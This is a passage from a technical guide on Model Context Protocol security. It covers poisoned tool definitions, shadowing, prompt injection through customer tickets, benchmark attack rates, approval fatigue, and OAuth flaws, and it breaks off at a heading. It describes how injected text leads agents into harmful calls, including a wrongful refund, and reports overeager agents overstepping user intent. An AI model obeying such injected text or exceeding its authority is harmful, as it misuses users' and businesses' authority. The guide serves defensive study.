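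Huang and colleagues report that MCPTox, an earlier benchmark with poisoned tools on 45 real servers, found much higher success rates, up to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. It counted the calls that models proposed, not the calls that were sent, so the figures are not directly comparable. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) also cites MCPTox as finding that more capable models were often easier to exploit, presumably because they follow instructions better. The July 2026 results don't support this as a general rule. Anthropic's newer models resisted far better than its older ones, while Mistral Large 3 did twice as badly as Mistral Large 2.

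Even a rate of 0.4% doesn't guarantee protection against a determined attacker. Shaikh and Montaruli built their scenarios from published techniques, which some models may have seen during training, and gave every model the same text, whereas real attackers can adjust their wording until it works. A model can also recognise an attack and still fail. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 described the text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call. Results also vary between runs. When Shaikh and Montaruli repeated the whole test, the overall rate moved by only 0.1 percentage points, but 635 of the 9,720 combinations got a different verdict. This variation is a reason to be careful with the table from Huang and colleagues, which gives a single verdict for each combination.

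### Hints about what a tool does

Annotations seem to be the part of a tool definition most useful for security. MCP has had them since version 2025-03-26. Besides a title, they contain four yes-or-no values for whether the tool only reads, whether its changes can destroy something, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether the tool interacts with the outside world. The specification calls them hints, and clients must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

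In a Model Context Protocol blog post, the maintainers argue for keeping tool annotations because many deployments have trusted servers. The shop wrote the order server, so its host can accept the annotation that `get_order` only reads and skip the confirmation. A company can also use annotations in its own rules, for example to require approval for every tool marked destructive. The maintainers acknowledge that a server can label a tool read-only and then delete files, and that annotations do not help the model resist prompt injection. For a guarantee, they point to network controls and sandboxing.

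The objection dates from the original review. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered how a client could use a flag that can't be trusted. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers.

The defaults seem to strengthen Hosmer's position. A host that follows them assumes that a tool without annotations may change things, destroy data and interact with external entities, and that it is not safe to call twice. An annotation can therefore only make such a host less cautious, which would help a malicious server. The maintainers report, however, that clients vary in how strictly they follow the defaults. In a host that does not follow them strictly, a warning that a tool is destructive could still help, even if it comes from an untrusted server.

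Annotations can also carry poisoned text. In the July 2026 test, this worked in 24.3% of 206 scored attempts, though the number of attempts suggests they all used the same scenario. A host that needs only the four yes-or-no values could withhold the rest of the annotations from the model.

At the time of the post, hosts made little use of annotations. Many servers left them out, and no client showed them in its approval prompts. Five proposals for new annotations were open, including one from GitHub and OpenAI on trust and sensitivity. The maintainers favour annotations that help a host notice risky combinations, such as a session in which the model has read private data and text from outsiders and can also send messages. Whether a tool for searching email is dangerous depends on what it is combined with, and its four hints don't describe the other tools available.

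### Reading and scanning definitions

The simplest defence is to show a person the full tool definition, as Invariant Labs recommends. This works better when the shop adds a server than when an employee is answering a customer. Microsoft advises organisations to treat tool descriptions like system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives its assistant, and to review changes to them as carefully. The reviewer has to see everything the model will see, including argument names and any unexpected fields.

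Automatic scanning can support the reviewer but misses a lot. Shaikh and Montaruli wrote a scanner that looks for instruction-like phrases, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of their 45 scenarios and flagged nine of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of those nine only mentioned a related tool by name, which good descriptions often do. The scanner missed instructions that read like company policy or were in another language, and it couldn't catch scenarios in which the harmful text arrived outside the description.

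A language model could catch more of these. In *Securing the AI Agent*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe a tool from the Chinese company Tencent that uses one to audit MCP servers. They had to protect the auditing model from the material it inspects, because a poisoned description can influence that model too.

The specification requires little checking of tool definitions. Over HTTP, clients must reject definitions that break certain format rules for marking arguments to be copied into message headers, but a definition can follow all of these rules and still contain a poisoned description.

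### Keeping names apart

The prefixes that the specification recommends prevent most name collisions, provided they come from the host's configuration and not from the name a server reports for itself. The documentation for the Model Context Protocol's Python SDK describes that name as unverified and suitable only for display, logging and debugging. Refusing duplicate tool names, as Pydantic AI does, is safer than guessing which tool a call refers to, but it also blocks two legitimate servers that both offer `search`.

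Neither measure stops shadowing. In the email and WhatsApp demonstrations, the poisoned description referred to the other server's tool by name, and the host sent the call to the correct server but with the wrong arguments.

### Pinning approved versions

Pinning means the host stores the approved definition, or a hash of it, and compares every later version against it. A hash is a short value computed from the text that changes whenever the text does. The comparison needs no language model and takes almost no compute. It should cover the whole definition, including the schema and annotations, because an attacker can use any part it leaves out.

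Shaikh and Montaruli found no such comparison in any of the frameworks they examined. When they reported the problem of changed definitions to the maintainers of the MCP software kit, the maintainers rejected the report, replying that hosts should review tool calls and that a notification under the attacker's control offers no protection. The maintainers are right about the notification, since a malicious server would not send it. But pinning does not need a notification, because the host fetches the new definition anyway. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the host did ask for a review of the call, but the dialog hid most of the message.

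Microsoft rejected a similar report about AutoGen, its agent framework, because an attacker would first have to control the server, and AutoGen's documentation describes servers as trusted. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's own example of the finance team, in which a trusted server becomes harmful after an update.

Honest developers often improve their tool descriptions, and if pinning triggers an alert for every minor edit, reviewers will start approving changes without reading them. Pinning also doesn't establish whether the first version was safe, and it doesn't detect changes to a server's code when the tool definition stays the same.

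### What cached lists do to detection

Version 2026-07-28 of the Model Context Protocol gives tool lists a lifetime, so a host may not notice a changed description until its cached copy expires, unless a change notice invalidates the copy immediately. This delay is harmless in itself, because the model also reads the old copy. If the host compares each newly fetched list with the approved version before the model sees it, a long lifetime doesn't let a changed definition reach the model unchecked.

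A poisoned definition is harder to get rid of once it is cached, because an honest operator who discovers and removes it can't recall the copies. The Model Context Protocol documentation also allows clients to keep using an expired list if they can't fetch a new one. A server can also mark a list as public, which lets a gateway store a copy and give it to everyone behind it, so one poisoned copy could reach a whole organisation. Servers built with the Python kit avoid both problems by default, since their lists expire immediately and are private unless developers change those settings, according to the Model Context Protocol.

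How long a host keeps the approved version of the tool list matters more than how long it caches the current one. All the frameworks in the July 2026 test fetched the list at most once per session. A host that discards the approved version when the session ends can't compare it with the next list, so it would miss a switch at the second launch like the one in the WhatsApp demonstration.

A central check can also miss changes. Because the tools on a list may depend on the caller's permissions, the shop's security staff might see a different list than the support staff's assistant does. Version 2026-07-28 forbids servers to vary their lists from one connection to another, but a malicious server could ignore this rule. Invariant Labs points out that a server could limit its attack to a short period or to particular users.

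### What a signature proves

Huang and colleagues propose that publishers sign their tool definitions and that hosts verify the signature before accepting a tool. The publisher computes the signature from the definition's text with a private key that only the publisher should have, and the host checks it with the matching public key. If the check succeeds, the text came from someone with the private key, and nobody has altered it since. This would protect the shop from a gateway that tampers with definitions and from a stranger who imitates the email provider, provided that the shop has the right public key.

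The check does not show the shop whether the text is trustworthy, because a malicious publisher can also sign a poisoned description. In Microsoft's example, the harmful update comes through the supplier's normal development process, so it would probably carry a valid signature. Signing and pinning work better together because the shop can detect a change by comparing the text with the pinned version and use the signature to identify who made it. Someone still has to read the new text and decide whether to accept it.

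Another proposal, TRUSTDESC, summarised in *Weighing the Envelope*, replaces the publisher's description of a tool with one generated from the tool's code, on the assumption that the code is a better guide to what the tool does. The shop could use this for its own order server and for local servers whose code it can inspect. It couldn't use it for the help-desk company's server, because that code runs on the company's machines and the shop sees only the definitions and results the server sends.

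## Choosing the call: the model's decision and the user's approval

The Model Context Protocol tools page for version 2026-07-28 describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them on its own, based on its understanding of the context and the user's prompts. The employee's request is therefore only one influence on which tool the model calls and with what arguments. A host could let the model only suggest calls and have the employee start each one, but this would save the shop's staff little work.

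### Identical calls with different causes

Suppose the order server receives this call, shown here without its metadata:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "refund_order",
    "arguments": { "order_id": "88310", "amount": 39.00 }
  }
}
```

The same refund request could come from any of three situations. The employee may have asked for the refund, and the shop's rules may allow it. The kettle may have arrived fifty days ago, too late for a refund, and text in the customer's ticket led the model to refund it anyway. Or the customer may have complained about order 88301, and the model swapped two digits and is now refunding a stranger. Because the request is identical, the shop can't tell these situations apart from the server's own log. It also needs the host's record of the conversation, which is why the Coalition for Secure AI recommends logging which prompt led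 to each call as well as the call itself.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adds two more causes of dangerous calls, based on experience with its coding assistant. One is overeagerness, where the model understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. In one internal example, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. The other is a misaligned model pursuing its own goal, which Anthropic said it didn't currently see in practice.

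### Why SQL injection had a fix

When the ticket induces the model to issue a refund, the model is a confused deputy because it uses the shop's authority for a customer who has none. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that many security professionals misunderstand this problem because it resembles SQL injection, which they know how to solve.

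Programs use SQL to give commands to databases. In SQL injection, a website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, and if the visitor typed a piece of SQL, the database may run it. The fix is a parameterised query, a template with a placeholder where the visitor's text belongs. The database works out what the command does from the template alone and treats the text as a value, even if it looks like SQL.

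This works because a database handles commands and values differently. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. In David C's view, marking data, training models to prioritize instructions and trying to detect attacks all impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one. These measures can make prompt injection less likely, but it may never be possible to prevent it completely.

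The shop also can't specify the assistant's next action in advance, the way a programmer specifies the command in a parameterised query, because it wants the ticket to influence that action. A careful order server protects its database from the model's arguments by never running an order number as a command, but the ticket can still affect which call the model chooses.

David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, for example by making it check on whose behalf it is acting. With a language model, they can only make confusion less likely and limit the damage, and if the remaining risk is too high, the task may not suit a language model. The post recommends giving a model that processes someone's text only that person's privileges, a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. After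 reading a ticket, the shop's assistant could then do only what the customer could do. It couldn't issue a refund, but it could draft one for the employee to issue.

### How often attacks succeed

The NCSC argument is about whether a guarantee is possible, so it gives little evidence of how often models fail. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) published an early measurement of this for MCP, *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, in October 2025. They gave ten models 65 ordinary tasks, such as finding national parks with hiking trails, and made 405 malicious tools by altering harmless ones. They ran the tools for real, then checked the workspace for signs that the attack had worked, such as a changed file. The benchmark predates the July 2026 specification, but it attacks tool names, descriptions, arguments and results, which are all still part of MCP.

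The attack success rate here is the share of attack instances in which the attacker's objective was achieved, averaged over the ten models:

| Stage | Attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Instructions in a tool's description | 20.2% |
| Invocation | An argument that the tool doesn't need | 76.5% |
| Response | A result that poses as the user | 45.7% |
| Response | A result that poses as an error message | 39.2% |
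| Response | Instructions in data fetched by an honest tool | 20.0% |
| Several stages | Seven combined attacks | 14.6% to 56.1% |

The average success rate across all twelve attack types was 40.35%. The attack with the highest rate may be less serious than that rate suggests, because the unneeded argument in the paper's example is only the model's name. Still, the result shows that models readily fill in whatever a tool's schema requests. A detector tested in the paper reduced the average success rate to 28.7%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 56.5% to 48.9%.

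Zhang and colleagues also report an "inverse scaling law", meaning that more capable models are more vulnerable. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed 86.4% of its tasks under attack and had the highest attack success rate, 60.9%. Llama 3.1 8B completed 34.1% and had the lowest, 19.7%. They attribute this to the skill with tools that carrying out an attack requires. If so, some attacks on weaker models fail only because the models can't carry them out. GPT-5 fits the pattern poorly, with 84.3% of tasks completed and an attack success rate of 37.2%. It obeyed tool results disguised as user messages in 0.3% of cases but filled in the unneeded argument in 98.8%.

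Newer work, like the July 2026 test of poisoned tool definitions, doesn't support a general rule that more capable models are more vulnerable. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models that scored better on a hard science test were slightly more robust, but the correlation was weak and not statistically significant. Model family and training seemed to matter more.

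These rates are much lower than the benchmark's, partly because they include every failed try and because an attack usually counted only if the model's final answer didn't reveal it. Still, at least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. However, participants could see the conversation before writing their attack, which a customer with a ticket form can't.

In *COPEX* (October 2026), Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues tested nine models in the same MCP set-up, with 375 trials each. The attack success rate per trial ranged from 44.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 81.6% for Grok 4.3. Attacks succeeded less often against two small models with about three billion parameters (61.1% and 64.5%) than against GPT-5.5 (67.5%), so susceptibility doesn't simply rise or fall with capability.

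However, these averages include attacks that the model can't see or prevent. Redirecting the network connection, for example, worked in every trial with every model. Results vary much more for malicious instructions in files, the attack closest to the shop's hostile ticket. In 15 trials per model, such attacks never succeeded against Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1 and always succeeded against GPT-5.5, GPT-5 Mini and Grok 4.3. The shop would learn more from these results than from the overall ranking. Birhan and colleagues also tried making four models reflect before each action, which consistently helped only one.

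Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the lowest attack success rates, from a test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The test ran each of 72 scenarios ten times, with browser tools provided through MCP. Without extra safeguards, an average of 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, compared with 19.03% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With each company's automatic review of actions switched on, the rates were zero and 5.83%. The attacks had been tuned against an older Claude model, so an attacker who tuned them against the newer ones might do better. Even so, good training seems to make successful prompt injection much rarer, although training can't rule it out the way a parameterised query rules out SQL injection.

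### What a person can judge from a prompt

One way to guard against a wrong choice by the model is to ask the user to approve the call. The Model Context Protocol overview states that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". This "must" isn't binding, because it is in lower case and the page makes such words binding only in capitals. The page also says that the protocol can't enforce the principle. The Model Context Protocol tools page recommends confirmation prompts. It also recommends showing the user a call's arguments before sending them, so that private data doesn't leave unnoticed.

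Seeing a call's arguments helps the user, but it often isn't enough. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hostile note in a vendor's document leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool is allowed and the recipient is correct, but an ordinary approval prompt doesn't show that the agent copied raw rows into the file several steps earlier.

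They tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions in total. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
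| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving volunteers more information. The further gain from the summary is uncertain, because its statistical range includes no effect. Even with the best prompt, volunteers approved nearly a quarter of unsafe requests, although they were probably more suspicious than they would be at work, where unsafe requests would be far less common.

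At the shop, a prompt that reads "Refund order 88310, £39?" lets the employee catch an absurd amount. To catch the other errors, the employee would also need the order number from the ticket, the delivery date and the thirty-day rule. A prompt that includes these takes longer to read, which becomes a problem when there are many prompts to review.

### Approval fatigue and "always allow"

People who see many prompts stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment that showed 1,053 paid testers a clearly dangerous command in place of one ordinary prompt. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about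 5% after fifty or more prompts.

The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing most prompts with automatic review. But the decline within sessions is harder to attribute to the setting, which stayed the same throughout.

Many users go further and switch the prompts off. Among Claude Code's users, 62% have bypassed permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and users' files. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. For example, a request to run a setup script looks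 routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so these settings aren't good evidence of trust. Refusing a request doesn't always give people control. One interviewee refused several requests, saw the agent try another approach, and couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit.

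Asking people to set rules in advance seems a reasonable way to reduce prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested such rules with 113 people without a professional software background. Each person supervised 18 simulated actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Some approved each action, some relied on automatic review, and some first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money.

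The group with rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 for the group asked to approve every action, but its rate of blocking overreach was 20.1 percentage points lower. Its members had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so they still made most decisions themselves. They personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

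Claude Code's auto mode has another model make the decision instead. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, but missed 17% of 52 real cases of overeager behaviour in an earlier Anthropic test. The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the proposed calls but not the tool results, so that hostile text in a result can't influence it. It therefore can't always determine where an argument came from. In the shop, such a reviewer would receive the request to handle ticket 4127 and the proposed refund for order 88310, but not the ticket itself, which named order 88301.

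### Rare and irreversible acts

These results are a reason to ask for approval selectively. Approval works better when prompts are few and people can understand them. In Yan's study, people who approved each action blocked the most overreach, but they had only 18 decisions to make, each described in plain terms. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they evidently read them.

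Another reason to keep approval for acts that the shop can't undo is that it comes before the act. Dziemian and colleagues point out that users tend to see only an agent's final response, and the successful attacks in their competition usually left no trace there. An employee who relies on the assistant's summary to learn of refunds might therefore never learn of one. Anthropic promotes automatic review but still recommends that people personally check high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems that a business depends on.

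The shop could therefore ask the employee only about refunds above a certain amount. The prompt should show the order and the relevant rule. It should also show whether the action can be reversed, which *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests for permission prompts generally. Attackers could keep their refunds below the threshold, so the shop would also need a policy check outside the model to limit the total refunded.

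The employee shouldn't be able to switch this prompt off. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests either a host configuration that ordinary users can't change or a confirmation request from the server through elicitation. With elicitation, the order server can write the question from the call it received, so the question doesn't rely on the model's description of its own action. The server still depends on the host to show the question to a person.

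### Tools that rely on the model's good sense

Server developers can also trust the model too much. The Coalition for Secure AI lists "overreliance on the LLM" as a separate threat, in which developers build overly permissive tools because they assume the model will use them correctly and safely. But the model may make a mistake or follow a prompt injection, and someone may replace it with a weaker model, usually without the server developer having any say.

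Suppose the order server offered a tool that runs any SQL command, with an instruction in its description to use it only for looking up orders and issuing refunds. A hostile ticket could lead the model to read every customer's address or delete the order table, and the only safeguard would be that instruction, which the model might not follow. Parameterised queries would not help, because the model would be writing the command itself. David C advises assuming that the worst outcome of a prompt injection is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the tools.

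The coalition recommends tools with a single, clearly defined purpose. The shop could offer one that looks up an order by its number and another that refunds it. The refund tool might not need an amount, since the server can read the price from its own database. That would leave one less argument that the model could get wrong or the customer could influence.

Narrow tools also make approval more useful. An employee can judge a request to refund order 88310 much better than a request to run a long database command. Broad tools make "always allow" especially risky, because one click covers everything the tool can do. Anthropic found that 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had rules that let it run interpreters such as Python without asking. Such a rule is nearly the same as allowing any command, because an interpreter will run whatever code the model writes.

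## Authorisation: what an access token proves and what it leaves open

When the host sends the refund call, the order server has to decide whether to carry it out. It doesn't receive the conversation, so it decides based on the request and the accompanying access token. Clients get access tokens through OAuth, a widely used standard that lets a program act for a user without learning the user's password. A token can identify the client making the call, the employee it is acting for and the permissions it has, but it contains nothing about why the model proposed the call.

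The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), which describes version 2026-07-28, makes authorisation optional and applies its OAuth rules only to HTTP. A local server that uses stdio might read its credentials from an environment variable that the user sets before starting the host. Any program that can read the variable has the credential, which MCP's rules on consent and audience don't cover. The OAuth flow therefore matters for remote servers, such as the shop's three.

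### From refusal to token

OAuth adds another party, the authorisation server, which logs the user in and issues tokens. The shop could run its own or use an identity company's.

The first time the assistant contacts the order server, it has no token, and the server refuses the request:

```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer resource_metadata="https://orders.shop.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource",
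                         scope="orders:read"
```

A scope is a named permission, and here the server requires only permission to read orders. "Bearer" means that anyone who holds the token can use it, including someone who stole it.

The client next has to find the right authorisation server. The address in the refusal leads to a short document listing the authorisation servers that the order server works with. If the refusal has no address, the client tries standard locations on the same site. The client then picks an authorisation server and fetches a second document, which gives the addresses for logging in and getting tokens. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the MCP project, notes that after these two fetches the client needs no configuration file and nobody has to paste in a secret.

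The second document also contains the authorisation server's identifier, called the issuer. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires the issuer to be identical to the identifier the client used to find the document. If a document from `attacker.example` gives `honest.example` as its issuer, the client must reject it.

Next, the client needs an identifier. The Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) offers three ways to get one. If the client's developer already has a relationship with the authorisation server's operator, they can agree on an identifier in advance. Otherwise, the client should use the web address of a metadata document published by its developer. This document gives the client's name and the addresses (redirect URIs) to which the authorisation server may send the user's browser after login. The third way is dynamic registration,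 where the client requests a new identifier from the authorisation server when it needs one. Version 2026-07-28 deprecates this method but still allows it for older authorisation servers.

Before opening the browser, the client generates a random secret, computes a hash of it, and records the issuer that should respond. The browser then opens the login page with a request that contains the client's identifier, the hash, the requested scopes and the address of the order server. The employee logs in and agrees to let the assistant read orders.

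The authorisation server sends the browser back to the client with a one-time authorisation code and, if it follows the recommendation, its issuer identifier. The client compares this identifier character by character with the one it recorded. If they differ, the client must stop and must not display any error message from the response.

If they match, the client sends the code and the original secret to the authorisation server, which hashes the secret and compares the result with the hash it received earlier. Someone who intercepted only the code couldn't exchange it for a token. This technique is called Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE). An MCP client must refuse to continue if the authorisation server doesn't advertise support for PKCE.

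The client receives an access token whose only audience is the order server, and must send it with every HTTP request. Each time, the order server must check that the token is valid and meant for it. It answers an invalid or expired token with a 401. If the token is valid but lacks a scope, the server should answer with a 403 that names the missing scope, so that the client can ask the user to grant it. MCP calls this step-up authorisation.

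The audience check depends partly on the authorisation server. Clients must always name the MCP server they want a token for, but an authorisation server that doesn't support this may ignore the name. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* still require the MCP server to reject any token it can't verify was issued for it.

### Five ways the flow can fail

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describe several attacks on this flow and on the servers behind it.

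Token passthrough happens when a server accepts tokens without checking their audience and forwards them to another service. Suppose the order server passed the assistant's token on to the company that processes the shop's payments. An attacker who stole a token meant for some other service might be able to use it at the order server. A client with a token that the payment company accepts could also call the company directly, avoiding any limits the order server imposes, and the payment company's logs might not show who really made a request. Under MCP, a server must reject tokens that aren't meant for it and must not forward the ones it receives. To call the payment company, the order server needs a separate token from the payment company's authorisation server.

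The confused deputy attack on proxy servers needs a particular set-up. Suppose the help-desk company's MCP server is a proxy for a third company's ticket database and uses one fixed client identifier there for all users. When an employee first approved the proxy, the third company stored that consent in a browser cookie. An attacker uses dynamic registration to register a client with the proxy, with a return address they control, and sends the employee a link. When the employee clicks it, the third company finds the cookie and skips the consent page. The proxy then sends an authorisation code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token and can act as the employee. PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the attacker's client started the flow and created the secret.

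The proxy must therefore ask for the user's consent to each new client before it forwards the user to the third company, so that consent for one client no longer counts for another. Its consent page must show the client's name, the scopes and the return address.

In a mix-up attack, the attacker controls one of the authorisation servers that a client uses and tries to get the client to send it a code from an honest one. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* (2026) explains that MCP is particularly exposed because an MCP host may deal with a dozen authorisation servers, some discovered only at runtime, whereas in classic OAuth many applications use one. PKCE alone doesn't help, because the client sends its secret to the attacker together with the code. The issuer check does help, because the code arrives with the honest server's identifier when the client expects the attacker's. But if the honest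 server neither sends its identifier nor announces that it will, the client may proceed without the check. The maintainers expect a future version to require servers to send the identifier.

Discovery creates another risk, because the client fetches web addresses that a server chose. A malicious server can supply an address inside the host's own network, an attack called server-side request forgery. If the shop's assistant runs in a cloud data centre, the client might contact an internal service that issues cloud credentials, and details of the response could reach the attacker through error messages. The rule here is less strict than the others. Clients that run on servers must consider the risk, and they should require encrypted connections, block private network addresses and apply the same checks to redirects. The guidance warns developers against writing their own address filters, because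 attackers can write an address in unusual forms or change the address a domain name points to after the check.

Metadata documents replace dynamic registration and close some of its openings to attack. But they also bring the same problem to authorisation servers, which now fetch addresses supplied by clients they don't know.

Someone other than the user can also obtain or guess a state handle. If the order server stored half-finished returns under handles and didn't check who was using them, that person could change the user's return. Servers should check on every call whether the caller may use the handle. They should also generate handles at random and store each one with the user ID from the verified token, so that it works only for that user.

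Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that handles are more exposed than the old session identifiers because they appear in the conversation, where injected text can reveal or replace them. The title is accurate only for servers that break the rule, since a handle tied to a user isn't a credential. But the rule doesn't fully protect the shop, because one employee works on many customers' returns and all of those handles belong to the same user. If a hostile ticket led the model to use another customer's handle, the check on the user would pass.

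### Changing rules and uneven practice

The first version of MCP had no authorisation rules, and every later version has added or tightened them. The table draws on *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026), the official change list, and *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

| Version | Main authorisation rules |
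|---|---|
| 2024-11-05 | None, so each developer decides |
| 2025-03-26 | OAuth 2.1 for HTTP, with PKCE; dynamic registration recommended |
| 2025-06-18 | Standard discovery of the authorisation server; tokens for one audience, which the server checks |
| 2025-11-25 | Metadata documents preferred; dynamic registration becomes a fallback |
| 2026-07-28 | Clients check the issuer when the response includes it; dynamic registration deprecated |

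Version 2026-07-28 also makes explicit that a client must not use credentials stored for one authorisation server with another. Dhamsania warns that servers from MCP's first year probably still rely on assumptions that the specification has dropped.

The rules on how long tokens last have changed less. A refresh token lets a client obtain new access tokens without asking the user again. Model Context Protocol version 2025-11-25 already required authorisation servers to keep replacing the refresh tokens of clients that can't store a secret safely, such as desktop applications. It only recommended short lifetimes for access tokens, and they are still only a recommendation. The NSA therefore slightly overstated the gap when it wrote in May 2026 that the core specification doesn't mandate any management of a token's lifetime.

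In an early scan, the security company Knostic found 1,862 MCP servers on the public internet and checked 119 by hand. All 119 listed their tools to anyone who asked. Kale reports that the internet-scanning company Censys counted 12,520 exposed MCP services in late April 2026. That count doesn't show how many of them lack protection.

Zhou and colleagues, a team led from Fudan University, give the most detailed breakdown. They found 7,973 live remote servers through two search engines for internet-connected devices and confirmed each with an MCP handshake. Of these, 40.55% exposed their tools without any authentication, 29% used a fixed token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth. Most of the open servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one let anyone query more than 5,000 records in a company's customer database, with names, phone numbers and addresses.

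Padilla found that 91.8% of servers lacked OAuth. The other study's comparable figure is about 70%, which includes servers with fixed keys because they also lack OAuth. The two teams found their servers in different ways, which may explain the rest of the difference.

Having OAuth doesn't mean that a server uses it well. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers (the same number as in Knostic's sample, by coincidence) and found at least one flaw in each. These were the most common:

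| Flaw | Servers affected |
|---|---|
| Dynamic registration accepts any return address from an anonymous client | 114 (95.8%) |
| A client can skip or weaken PKCE | 81 (68.1%) |
| The consent page doesn't show the return address | 72 (60.5%) |
| The server accepts return addresses that differ from the registered one | 28 (23.5%) |

The first flaw lets an attacker register a client that sends codes to the attacker's own address, but the attacker still has to persuade a user to follow a link and approve the request. If the consent page also hides the return address, the user has little chance of noticing.

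The 119 servers are not a fair sample of all OAuth servers. The team started with 2,428 and kept only those that supported dynamic registration and that it could test from start to finish, which excluded 316 with strict company access controls. The first row of the table therefore doesn't apply to servers without dynamic registration. OAuth had a poor record before MCP, too. An earlier study that Zhou and colleagues cite found that 97 of 100 OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed. It also found that attackers could get around PKCE at 43% of the providers that supported it, so MCP servers may be somewhat worse on PKCE.

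Protection against mix-up attacks depends on authorisation servers sending the issuer identifier. Zhou and colleagues published their results in May 2026, before the current specification, so those results can't show how many servers now send it.

### A valid token for the wrong refund

Suppose the shop has avoided every one of these flaws. The assistant proposes to refund order 88310, and the order server receives the call with a token. Some authorisation servers issue tokens that the receiving server can read directly. Such a token might contain:

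```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
  "sub": "employee-17",
  "client_id": "https://assistant.example/client.json",
  "aud": "https://orders.shop.example/mcp",
  "scope": "orders:read refunds:write",
  "exp": 1796490000
}
```

The token's fields give its issuer, employee, client, audience, scopes and expiry time. The order server uses them to confirm that the shop's own authorisation server issued the token, and that the token is meant for the order server, has not expired and permits refunds.

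All of this is still true if the kettle arrived fifty days ago and the ticket's text led the model to refund it anyway. Nobody has stolen or forged anything. The assistant is the employee's, and the employee is allowed to issue refunds. The token contains nothing about the customer whose text caused the call, because the customer took no part in the OAuth flow. The authorisation server may have issued the token before the assistant opened the ticket, or even before the customer wrote it.

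The order server's database receives even less information about each request. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) points out that systems behind an MCP server typically receive only that server's identity, not the identity of the agent that made the request or the intent behind it. In the shop, the database receives the order server's password, whichever employee or ticket prompted the query.

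A malicious program on the user's computer can also impersonate a legitimate client. Desktop applications usually receive their authorisation codes at an address on that computer, known as `localhost`. A client's metadata document proves that its developer controls a website, but it can't prove which program is listening at the `localhost` address. The malicious program can therefore present the address of a legitimate client's document, and the user will see that client's name on the consent page. Authorisation servers must display the host name of the return address and should add a warning for `localhost`, but the attack is still difficult to detect, according to the official guidance.

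Tokens still protect the shop because each one has a single audience. A malicious ticket server can't use the token it receives from the assistant to issue refunds at the order server. It has to get the model to make the call, which is harder and less reliable than using a stolen token.

### Smaller scopes

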